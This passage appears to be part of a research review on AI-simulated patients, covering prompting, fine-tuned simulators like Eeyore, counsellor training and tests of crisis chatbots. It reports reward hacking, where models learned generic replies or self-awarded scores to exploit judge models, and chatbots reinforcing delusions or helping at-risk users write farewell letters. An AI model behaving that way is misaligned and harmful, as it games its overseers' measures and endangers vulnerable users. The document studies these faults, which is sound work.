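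SimBench's questionnaire results offer some support for the idea that post-training is the cause. Even the best models did very poorly at predicting people's answers about manipulating others and about conspiracy theories, often worse than if they had assumed that answers were split evenly among the options. Hu and colleagues suggest that training may make models less able to simulate such views.

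The safety explanation doesn't fit the depression results well. A safety rule would be most likely to suppress thoughts of death or self-harm, yet in *The Average Patient* the models reported these more often than real people with similar total scores. A rule might still affect what a simulated client says in conversation without changing its questionnaire scores. But it can hardly affect Callum, because saying that he is bored by business studies breaks no rule.

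Testing whether safety training is the cause requires comparing two post-trained versions of one model, one with safety training and one without, as each plays a bored student, a hopeless student and a suicidal one. If safety training is the cause, removing it should improve the portrayal of the suicidal student most and leave that of the bored student unchanged. Comparing a base model with a post-trained one can't isolate the effect of safety training, because post-training includes other training too.

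## What prompts, real profiles and further training change

People who build simulated patients can try to improve them without knowing what causes their faults. The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. A bigger step is to give the model a real person's symptoms instead of having it generate them. Further training is the biggest change, because it alters the model itself. A remedy might correct a patient's mood, make patients differ more from one another, or keep them believable as a conversation goes on, but achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

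### Different prompts

*The Average Patient* tested several prompts on seven models, each time asking for answers to the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. It measured variety as the average difference between the answers of two simulated people with the same total score, as a percentage of the average difference between two real people with that score. The table gives medians across the models.

| What the model received | Variety, compared with real people | Answers of "not at all" | Totals in the intended severity band |
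|---|---|---|---|
| One-line persona | 16% | 0.0% | 39% |
| One-line persona and a reminder that people differ | 29% | 0.1% | 48% |
| One-line persona and an invented biography | 23% | 0.0% | 47% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% | 0.2% | 68% |
| Five real people's completed questionnaires | 48% | 0.5% | 83% |
| TalkDep's detailed personas | 41% | 0.0% | no band given |
| Intake forms for simulated counselling clients | 39% | 1.1% | no band given |
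| Real people | 100% | 9.9% | – |

The "not at all" column covers the eight symptoms other than thoughts of death or self-harm, for people with totals from 15 to 24.

The reminder that people differ nearly supplied the expected answer. It included the statement that most people have some of the nine problems not at all, and ended with "Answer as one specific person, not as an average." Variety nearly doubled, but the typical model still answered "not at all" only about 0.1 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, at 6.5 percent.

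Giving models a target total score instead of the word "moderate" mainly corrected the simulated patients' overall severity. GPT-4.1 and two of the Gemini models then produced totals in the intended severity band at least 99 percent of the time, but the models still spread those totals over too many symptoms. Letting a model reason before answering had a similar effect. Reasoning raised the share of GPT-5-mini's totals in the intended band from 52 percent to 98 or 99 percent, but about nine in ten of its more severely depressed patients still had all nine symptoms.

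Detailed personas made the simulated patients more varied but not more realistic. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell simulated answers from real ones, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. It scored 0.81 for the one-line persona, 0.86 for the TalkDep personas and 0.88 for the intake forms, so the detailed patients were slightly easier to spot. One reason is how often the simulated patients reported thoughts of death or self-harm. Those with a one-line persona did so too often, while those based on the intake forms did so too rarely, at most 20 percent of the time compared with 42 percent for real people in this range. The simulated answers were harder to spot when the model received real questionnaires (0.68) or a target total (0.69).

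The details in the intake forms also had little effect on the models' answers. The researchers used 400 different forms, with enough information for every client to answer differently. Depending on the model, only 43 to 68 percent of the answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 or 98 percent for real people with the same total scores. None of the 52 combinations of model and setting that the researchers compared produced more than 57 percent of the variety in real people's answers.

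Prompts aimed at mood have had modest effects too. Bai and colleagues, whose simulated people were too agreeable and too calm, kept the same characters but told DeepSeek not to appear "perfect, overly positive, or idealized" and to pick the true answer even if it was negative. The overall distance from human personality scores fell by about a tenth, from 70.25 to 63.45. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism moved closer to human levels, but extraversion and openness moved further away.

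Changing the characters had a much larger effect, as it had for neuroticism alone. The distance was 51.21 when DeepSeek invented them in the manner of a novelist, and 23.75 when they came from human-written fiction. For Harold, the pessimist, a fuller account of his life may therefore help more than an instruction to be less cheerful. These are average scores from one model, so they don't show whether the simulated people varied as much as real ones.

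Bai and colleagues tested whether more detailed profiles make characters easier to tell apart. They gave five characters a full profile and a short one containing only a few facts, and had each version answer the personality test 300 times. They then used a sorting program to separate the answers of pairs of characters, where a score of 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect separation. Four of the five pairs scored above 0.95 even with the short profiles. The most similar pair scored 0.08 with short profiles and 0.92 with full ones. Detail seems to matter most for people whose basic facts are similar, such as two depressed chemistry students of the same age.

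None of these tests followed anyone through a conversation, where Gong and colleagues' prompts kept clients' moods low but often completely flat.

### Real people's symptoms

When a model gives every patient the same symptoms, a researcher can specify each patient's symptoms in the prompt. In another part of *The Average Patient*, five models received a real survey respondent's PHQ-9 answers as private background and were told never to recite them as a list. For Ruth, the depressed chemistry student, the background would include sleeping badly nearly every day, feeling like a failure on several days, and having no trouble with her appetite. An interviewer with a fixed script then asked about each symptom in turn, and another model filled in the PHQ-9 from the transcript.

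These interviews varied far more than those in which the models received only the severity of a patient's depression. Over eight symptoms, the average difference between two patients was 3.30 to 4.91 points, compared with 0.36 to 1.01 in the severity-only interviews. The interviews based on fuller profiles had half to two thirds of the variety in the real answers the models had received. Every symptom in a patient's profile appeared in the interview, and about 85 percent of the symptoms absent from the profile were also absent from the interview.

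However, mild symptoms tended to come across as more frequent than the profile specified. Five graduate students without clinical training read 64 of the transcripts and rated the symptoms. When the profile gave a symptom as present on "several days", the students rated it as more frequent 75 percent of the time, and the model that rated the same transcripts did so 91 percent of the time. Since the students made this error too, part of it probably came from how the patients talked. For example, Ruth might describe feeling like a failure so vividly that a reader would assume she feels it most days.

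The model supplies the wording of these interviews, but the pattern of symptoms comes from the survey respondent. A trainee counsellor can learn from the wording, because clients don't normally present their symptoms as a list of frequencies. A researcher studying which symptoms occur together would learn little that wasn't already in the survey, and the interviews would distort some of what the survey recorded.

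The pattern doesn't have to come from a real person. The researchers also generated profiles with a graded response model, a statistical model that estimates how likely each answer is at a given overall level of depression. These profiles varied as much as real ones, and interviews based on them varied about as much as interviews based on real people. Although the invented profiles lacked the usual link between bodily symptoms such as bad sleep and tiredness, they supplied most of the variety that the language models had failed to produce.

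Researchers could use the same method for other states. A model could play Callum, the bored student, from a real student's answers to the Academic Motivation Scale, or Denise, the ambivalent smoker, from a real smoker's separate ratings of what they like and dislike about smoking. The PHQ-9 interviews don't show whether either portrayal would last through a conversation, because the interviewer asked nine questions and offered no help, so the patients had no occasion to recover too soon.

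### Eeyore, a model trained to play depressed clients

*Eeyore* describes a small model (8 billion parameters) that its developers trained specifically to portray depression. They began with 5,618 human conversations from depression forums on Reddit, counselling videos and an emotional-support collection. Moderate and severe cases were too common, so they filtered and rebalanced the set, leaving 3,042.

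GPT-4o then extracted a profile of the distressed person from each conversation, covering their circumstances, the severity of 18 symptoms, and habits of thought such as overgeneralising. Six experts checked a sample and accepted 85 percent of the extracted details, though more than half of those were inferred rather than stated by the person.

The first round of training taught the model to write the distressed person's side of a conversation from the profile. After this training, its replies fitted 96 percent of a profile's details on average, but fewer than a third of the replies fitted every detail.

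To correct these small errors, the developers needed pairs of better and worse replies. They made the worse ones by altering 30 percent of a profile, for example by changing a severe symptom to a mild one, and having the model reply from the altered version. They kept 1,933 pairs in which the reply from the true profile followed that profile more closely and the other reply was still plausible. Finally, ten mental health professionals chatted with the model and at each turn chose whichever of two replies was more like that of a real depressed person with the same profile. The developers used 250 of these 317 judgements.

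Both sets of pairs trained the model through direct preference optimisation. If $y_w$ is the better reply and $y_l$ the worse one, training reduces

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is a reply's probability before this stage, $\pi$ is its probability now, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better reply gains more probability than the worse one. Developers use the same method to make assistants more helpful. Here it rewarded a convincing depressed person instead.

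Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students then compared Eeyore with GPT-4o playing the same patients using Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, the two frameworks that PSI-Bench later tested. Eeyore scored higher on all five qualities, though not every difference was statistically significant. Its largest leads were in avoiding polished, AI-like replies and expressing emotion subtly. The ratings didn't cover whether the simulated patients differed enough from one another or cheered up too soon.

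Eeyore's developers argue that companies optimise general-purpose models to be positive, supportive and safe, which puts an "inherent ceiling" on how well prompts can make them sound depressed. In their experiment, two prompting methods with GPT-4o did worse than Eeyore, a specially trained small model. Another prompt might have done better, so the experiment doesn't test whether there is a ceiling. A fairer test would try many prompts on the same small model without the special training and see whether the results levelled off below Eeyore's.

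It is also unclear which part of the training helped, and how much the 250 expert judgements contributed. The developers didn't test versions with a stage left out, because expert ratings are expensive and their automatic interviewer couldn't distinguish the three simulators, scoring them all between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5.

Eeyore's training limits how well it could simulate withdrawn or resistant clients. Only 249 of the 3,042 training conversations, about 8 percent, involve someone with high resistance to support. The trained model also tended to end its messages early, so the developers adjusted it to write longer ones. That may make practice sessions more useful, but some depressed people do stop after a word or two.

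Among later simulated patients, PatientAct makes disclosure depend on trust, and *The Average Patient* describes another as drawing on people's social-media histories over time. Other researchers have trained models to imitate people in general.

### Training on human behaviour

In the largest open project of this kind, *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) continued training base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public collections, including chatbot logs, Reddit threads and psychology experiments. Many of the conversations had no description of the speakers, so the researchers generated one from the first 60 percent of the turns. This kept the description from revealing how the conversation ended. The same precaution would be useful when simulating depressed clients.

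Next, they used rewards to train a separate expert model for each of 23 tasks, then trained the final model to imitate the experts' best answers. With only 8 billion parameters, the final model averaged 64.6 out of 100 on those tasks, close to GPT-5.5 at 65.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 65.5. None of the tasks is specifically about low mood or lack of motivation. On many of them, the same judge model supplied the training rewards and scored the final answers, so some of the gain may come from fitting that judge's scoring.

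The training did correct faults that matter when simulating depressed patients. After training on human behaviour, replies matched people's in length, whereas a comparison model trained on ordinary assistant conversations wrote replies about twice as long. In a separate test, the final model played customers dealing with an AI agent in 165 shopping and airline tasks. It scored 93.2 for reacting to the agent as people do, and real people scored 93.5. This is the closest any of these remedies comes to a test of behaviour over a whole conversation, although the customers had clear goals and Callum has none.

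Zhou and colleagues also found that rewards from a judge model can go badly wrong. On some tasks the judge deducted points for each mistake, so the model learned to give short, generic replies such as "I'm okay" or "I'm fine", which left little room for mistakes. In a social role-play, it learned to announce that the relationship deserved a perfect score. The researchers fixed the short replies by scoring against a set of criteria and rewarding answers that resembled the real ones in length and wording.

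A model with this fault might seem to play Callum perfectly, because he would also answer "Fine". But it would give the same answer when playing Joan, the cheerful striver, who would want to talk about her half marathon. A short answer is good evidence of fidelity only if the model gives long answers when the person it is playing would.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a different reward. Other methods train a model to match what a person actually wrote, but the same person could have written many other things. Wang and colleagues instead showed a judge model the person's past messages, the real reply and a generated one, and asked which was the human's. The judge gave a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply seemed much more likely to be human, to 7, if the generated one did. The reward was

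$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

so a reply gained nothing by scoring above 5. The researchers added this limit because early versions had learned to seem more human than the humans, a sign that they were exploiting the judge. They also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one.

They then showed 360 people pairs of replies and asked them to pick the real one. In chatbot conversations, people chose the generated reply 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model trained to match the real reply's content. On Reddit threads, the two models were about equal, at 50 and 52 percent. Since 50 percent means people couldn't tell the difference, these are good results for a small model.

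Fooling a judge shows only that a reply is plausible, although the judge here had the person's history. A judge might prefer a generated reply that fits the history too neatly to the real one, and a judge who expects Denise to be consistent could penalise a reply in which she contradicts herself. Each generated reply also continued a real conversation, so errors couldn't build up from turn to turn as they do when a simulated client recovers too fast. Training a depressed client this way would require past messages from real depressed people, which are harder to get than Reddit posts.

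### What the remedies suggest about the cause

When further training improves a simulation, that doesn't show that post-training had made it worse. Eeyore began as a post-trained Llama assistant, so post-training had not prevented the model from learning to simulate depression convincingly. But its success is equally consistent with the base model never having been good at simulating depression.

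Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they applied their training to both base models and assistants. On the 23 tasks, the version that started from an assistant scored slightly higher than the one that started from a base model, 65.7 to 64.6. In the customer-service test, the version that started from a base model scored higher for reactions, 93.2 to 83.6, as did the one in a smaller pair, 82.2 to 62.1. Post-training may therefore still affect how a simulated person reacts after further training, even if it doesn't affect most other tasks.

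However, the comparison isn't clean, because the experts whose answers the final 8-billion-parameter model imitated had all started as assistants. Even the version built on a base model therefore learned partly from assistants. Finished assistants also differed widely in the customer-service test. With no special training, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about 88 for reactions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 scored about 45, so something more specific than being an assistant must explain the gap.

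The other explanation is that personas contain too little information. In support of this, using real questionnaires tripled the variety of the answers without any change to the model. But reminding the models that people differ nearly doubled the variety, even though the reminder contained nothing about the individual patient. The models could evidently produce more variety from a one-line persona than they did by default. And when a profile specified every symptom, a third to a half of the variety was still lost. Some of that loss happened because raters had to guess how often symptoms occurred from a conversation, but the exaggeration of mild symptoms suggests that the models contributed too.

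None of these remedies supplies the missing text, which remains a possible cause. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection consists largely of behaviour performed in writing for an audience. More text of that kind might improve the simulations of Ruth and Denise but barely change Callum's, because he wouldn't bother to post anything.

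## Consequences for training, testing and research

A fault in a simulated patient may make it useless for one purpose but hardly matter for another. A patient with too many symptoms may do no harm in a first practice session, but testing a tool that detects symptoms requires patients who lack some of them.

### Training counsellors

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on training 94 novices in Britain and the United States, all with less than a year of counselling experience. Each novice held three text chats with patients played by GPT-4o: ten minutes with a man who was lonely after the holidays, twenty with a veteran whom a court had ordered into therapy, and ten with a young adult who had low mood. During the second chat, a randomly chosen group could also read AI feedback and a suggested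 alternative for every message they sent.

Experienced counsellors designed the patients and wrote rules for them, such as that they should doubt encouraging words and not be too self-aware. Classifiers then rated how well the trainees used four skills. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of a trainee's messages in each category between the first and last chats. Statistically significant changes are in bold.

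| Trainee's messages | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | **−9.6** | +5.4 |
| Strong reflections of what the patient said | +1.4 | **+3.7** |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | **+6.6** |
| Inappropriate suggestions | **−5.9** | −5.5 |

Novices can improve on measured skills by practising with imperfect simulated patients, at least when they also get feedback. The benefit of the feedback itself is clear only for empathy, where the changes in the groups with and without feedback differed by 15 points. The feedback group also improved on questions and reflections, but not significantly more than the other group.

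The experiment had no group that practised without AI, so it can't show whether simulated patients are better or worse than role-play between students. The final test used another simulated patient in the same 75-minute session, and real clients may respond differently. The feedback model and the classifiers were also trained on the same collection of expert annotations, so trainees who followed the feedback were partly learning to do what the classifiers scored highly.

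The fall in empathy is the most worrying result. Louie and colleagues think trainees adapted to how the patients reacted. The patients had instructions to resist suggestions, so trainees in both groups made fewer bad ones. But the patients responded the same way to empathetic and cold messages, so trainees without feedback had no reason to keep being empathetic. The last patient was also less forthcoming, which may have led trainees to ask for information instead of showing empathy. That can't explain the difference between the groups, because both met the same patients in the same order.

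At least 88 of the 94 trainees rated each simulated patient as authentic, with average scores above 6 out of 7. The trainees who practised alone became more confident in their listening skills while their empathy fell. If the explanation is right, trainees can pick up a bad habit from a simulated patient that nearly all of them find convincing.

By the same reasoning, a patient who always opens up and recovers would teach trainees that whatever they just did had worked. Sabour and colleagues gave their automated judge a list of signs that a client is artificial, including making an action plan within a single session, repeating the therapist's language, and moving neatly from problem to insight to plan. A beginner could easily mistake all of these for signs of good counselling. After a few weeks of such clients, a trainee might give Ruth, the depressed student, some advice about sleep, hear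 her agree, and not know what to do when she comes back the next week feeling just as low.

Constant resistance also limits what trainees can practise. One trainee complained that the simulated patients politely refused every suggestion, whereas most real people would eventually call one a good idea "just to get you to shut up". Callum, the bored student, would do that, and trainees need practice in noticing that his agreement means nothing. Trainees also need to get used to silence, but these patients replied almost instantly. Several trainees felt rushed, and one asked the veteran again about something he had already explained.

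Louie and colleagues didn't vary how easily the patients recovered. A direct test would have one group of trainees practise with patients who cheer up quickly and another with patients who stay low. Both groups would then counsel an actor whose mood doesn't lift.

### Testing AI counsellors

Developers often test an AI counsellor by having one model play the client and another score the conversation. In Yang and colleagues' study, the simplest simulated clients all became motivated to change. A test that counted motivated clients would therefore give a mediocre counsellor the highest possible score and couldn't distinguish it from a better one.

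Compliant clients also make some counselling skills impossible to assess. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) evaluated 18 Japanese-language sessions in which AI counsellors talked to simulated clients about problems at work. The clients showed little resistance or ambivalence, and their average rating for naturalness was below the midpoint of the scale. If Denise, the ambivalent smoker, never defends the cigarette she smokes by the back door, nobody can judge how well a counsellor would respond.

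Qin and colleagues also had an automated judge score the 19 AI counsellors in their tests. Models built specifically for counselling lost more points than general-purpose models when the clients resisted, a weakness that was less apparent with cooperative clients. The general-purpose models scored highest on most measures even with resistant clients. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the judge rewarding fluent replies that avoid the resistance instead of dealing with it. Those models may have deserved some of their lead, but a test with more difficult clients is still unsound if the judge can't recognise good handling of resistance.

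*Beyond Compliance* (2026) deals with this by having people do part of the scoring. Its resistant client, ResistClient, uses 100 client profiles in conversations with counselling models and general ones such as GPT-5.1. Human raters score how well the counsellor handled resistance, how far the session drifted from useful therapy, and how much progress followed each episode of resistance. A counsellor that changes the subject whenever the client objects should score badly on progress, however fluent it is.

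### Testing tools that assess patients

Sameness causes a different problem for software that interviews people and works out their symptoms. In *The Average Patient*, the researchers treated their scripted interviewer and the model that filled in the PHQ-9 from its transcripts as a single assessment agent. They compared it with an imaginary agent that reports every symptom as present without listening to anything. If a share $a$ of the patients' symptoms is absent, the imaginary agent is right about

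$$1-a$$

of them. Patients who received a real person's symptoms lacked 18.8 percent of the eight symptoms other than thoughts of death or self-harm. The imaginary agent therefore got 81 percent right, while the real one got 96 to 98 percent.

The test was useless with patients given only a severity level. They lacked at most 0.3 percent of these symptoms, so the imaginary agent would be right at least 99.7 percent of the time. A developer who used only these patients could release a tool that reported that everyone had trouble sleeping, because the test would not reveal the error.

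The same patients made the agent look worse at judging severity than it was. It placed 42 to 61 percent of the patients with real symptoms in the right severity band, but only 20 to 26 percent of those with a stated severity. Nearly all the patients described as having mild to moderately severe depression were rated above their band, as they were when models answered the questionnaire directly. The model that rated the transcripts doesn't fully explain the gap, because human raters showed a similar one on a sample of the interviews, 56 percent compared with 35 percent.

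Training a new tool on simulated patients can pass such errors on to it. When the researchers trained a screening model on simulated answers, it was less accurate than one trained on answers from real people with the same total scores, and its predicted probabilities were less reliable.

### Simulated users in crisis

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published a much larger test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 with 157 simulated users, many of them designed to be difficult. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped to define, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user to reach human support.

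Transluce also used patterns from real chats to make its simulated users write more like people who talk to chatbots, and to check how realistic they were. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations themselves. Using these patterns corrects some of the errors that come from imagining what a person in crisis would type, but it can't guarantee that a simulated user changes over a conversation as a real one would.

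The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2 to 36 percent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never encouraged suicide, but they still helped with tasks such as writing a story about suicide or a farewell letter, even when details suggested that the user was at risk.

A simulated user who announces their despair in the opening message would not have exposed that fault. Simulated clients tend to reveal too much too soon, so a test that relies on their default behaviour will mostly measure how chatbots respond to obvious distress, which chatbots now handle much better. To find the remaining failures, testers need users who ask for help with a letter without explaining why they want it.

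Simulation lets researchers test every model on the same 157 users, which is impossible with real people, and no suicidal person has to talk to a chatbot that might harm them. If a chatbot helps a simulated user write a farewell letter, it has produced that letter even if the user was unconvincing. A test that finds no failures is weaker evidence, because real users may behave in ways that none of the simulated ones did. The percentages also don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Transluce chose many of its simulated users for being difficult.

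### Experiments on simulated distress

Using simulated people to study real ones is harder to defend, because the simulated behaviour is itself the result. But human studies of distress are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical. For example, researchers could not repeatedly make the same depressed patient sadder, under identical conditions, to find out which exercise helped.

In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Magdalena Wekenborg of TU Dresden and colleagues propose using language models for some of this work (Iraola Iribarren, *Could AI transform mental health research?*, Euronews, 2026). According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), they gave six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, prompts meant to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry or stress, and then had the models fill in rating scales. Mindfulness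 exercises, such as a breathing exercise, lowered the scores again. After a sad prompt, the models completed sentences more negatively, as people with depression tend to.

Wekenborg and colleagues suggest using the models to refine hypotheses and try out treatments before a human study, because researchers can repeat identical conditions as often as they like. They don't claim that the models have emotions.

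Two outside experts commented on the results in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*. Héctor Aceituno Cea, a neurosurgeon, praised the study's design, including its neutral condition, which lowered the scores much less than the mindfulness exercise did. But sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels after the exercise, and the researchers tested only one model for negative sentence completions. Alba María Mármol Romero, who studies AI and mental health, warned that models tend to work out which answer an evaluator wants.

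Wekenborg told Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* that people always ask whether the models simply recognise the experiment and play along. Psychologists have written a great deal about sad people's negative interpretations, so a model could reproduce the effect from its training text. It would then do well on known effects but be a poor guide to new treatments, which researchers would most want to try out.

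### A study of who drops out

A simulation also cannot answer questions about behaviour that never occurs in it. Suppose a researcher wants to know which patients drop out of a twelve-week treatment for depression. Among 400 real patients, 300 see some point in the treatment, and 30 of them drop out. The other 100 see no point in it, and 60 of them drop out. Patients who see no point in the treatment are therefore six times as likely to drop out, so the clinic should telephone them as soon as they miss a session.

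The researcher runs the study on simulated patients instead, and all 400 attend every session, so the dropout rate is zero in both groups. The simulation contains no information about whether seeing a point in treatment affects who stays, but a careless researcher might conclude that there is no effect.

The missing dropouts can also reverse a comparison between treatments. The next table uses invented figures for a demanding treatment and a gentle one, with improvement measured in points on a depression questionnaire.

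| | Demanding treatment | Gentle treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who finish | 50% | 90% |
| Improvement in those who finish | 8 | 6 |
| Improvement in those who leave | 1 | 1 |
| Average improvement in everyone who started | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The gentle treatment does more good overall because most people stay to the end. If simulated patients improved exactly as much as the real patients who finish, but never dropped out, the demanding treatment would look better, with an improvement of 8 points against 6. A researcher relying on these results would choose the wrong treatment, even though the simulation was accurate for patients who finish.

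A researcher could program, say, 60 percent of the simulated patients who see no point in treatment to drop out. The results would then show about 60 percent of them dropping out, because that was the instruction. If the figure came from a clinic's records, the simulation could still help with planning, for example by estimating how many patients a trial needs to recruit, but the knowledge about who drops out would have come from the clinic.

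### Where simulation is still useful

Piloting questions is a reasonable use, because a mistake does little harm and the human study will follow anyway. Before interviewing depressed students, a researcher could try the questions on several simulated versions of Ruth. One version might take "Are you managing?" to be about money, or give an answer that leads to a follow-up question that makes no sense. Researchers can also use simulated answers to test the software and analysis before collecting real data. Someone preparing a trial could give the simulated patients known symptoms and check that the analysis recovers them.

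Researchers still need human data to find out how common a state is, which symptoms occur together, how long ambivalence lasts, whether a treatment works and who abandons it.

Simulated respondents don't get tired or quit because a questionnaire is too long, so even a pilot with them can't show whether 68 items are too many for someone who is depressed. The researcher would have to give the questionnaire to some depressed students and see how many finish it.
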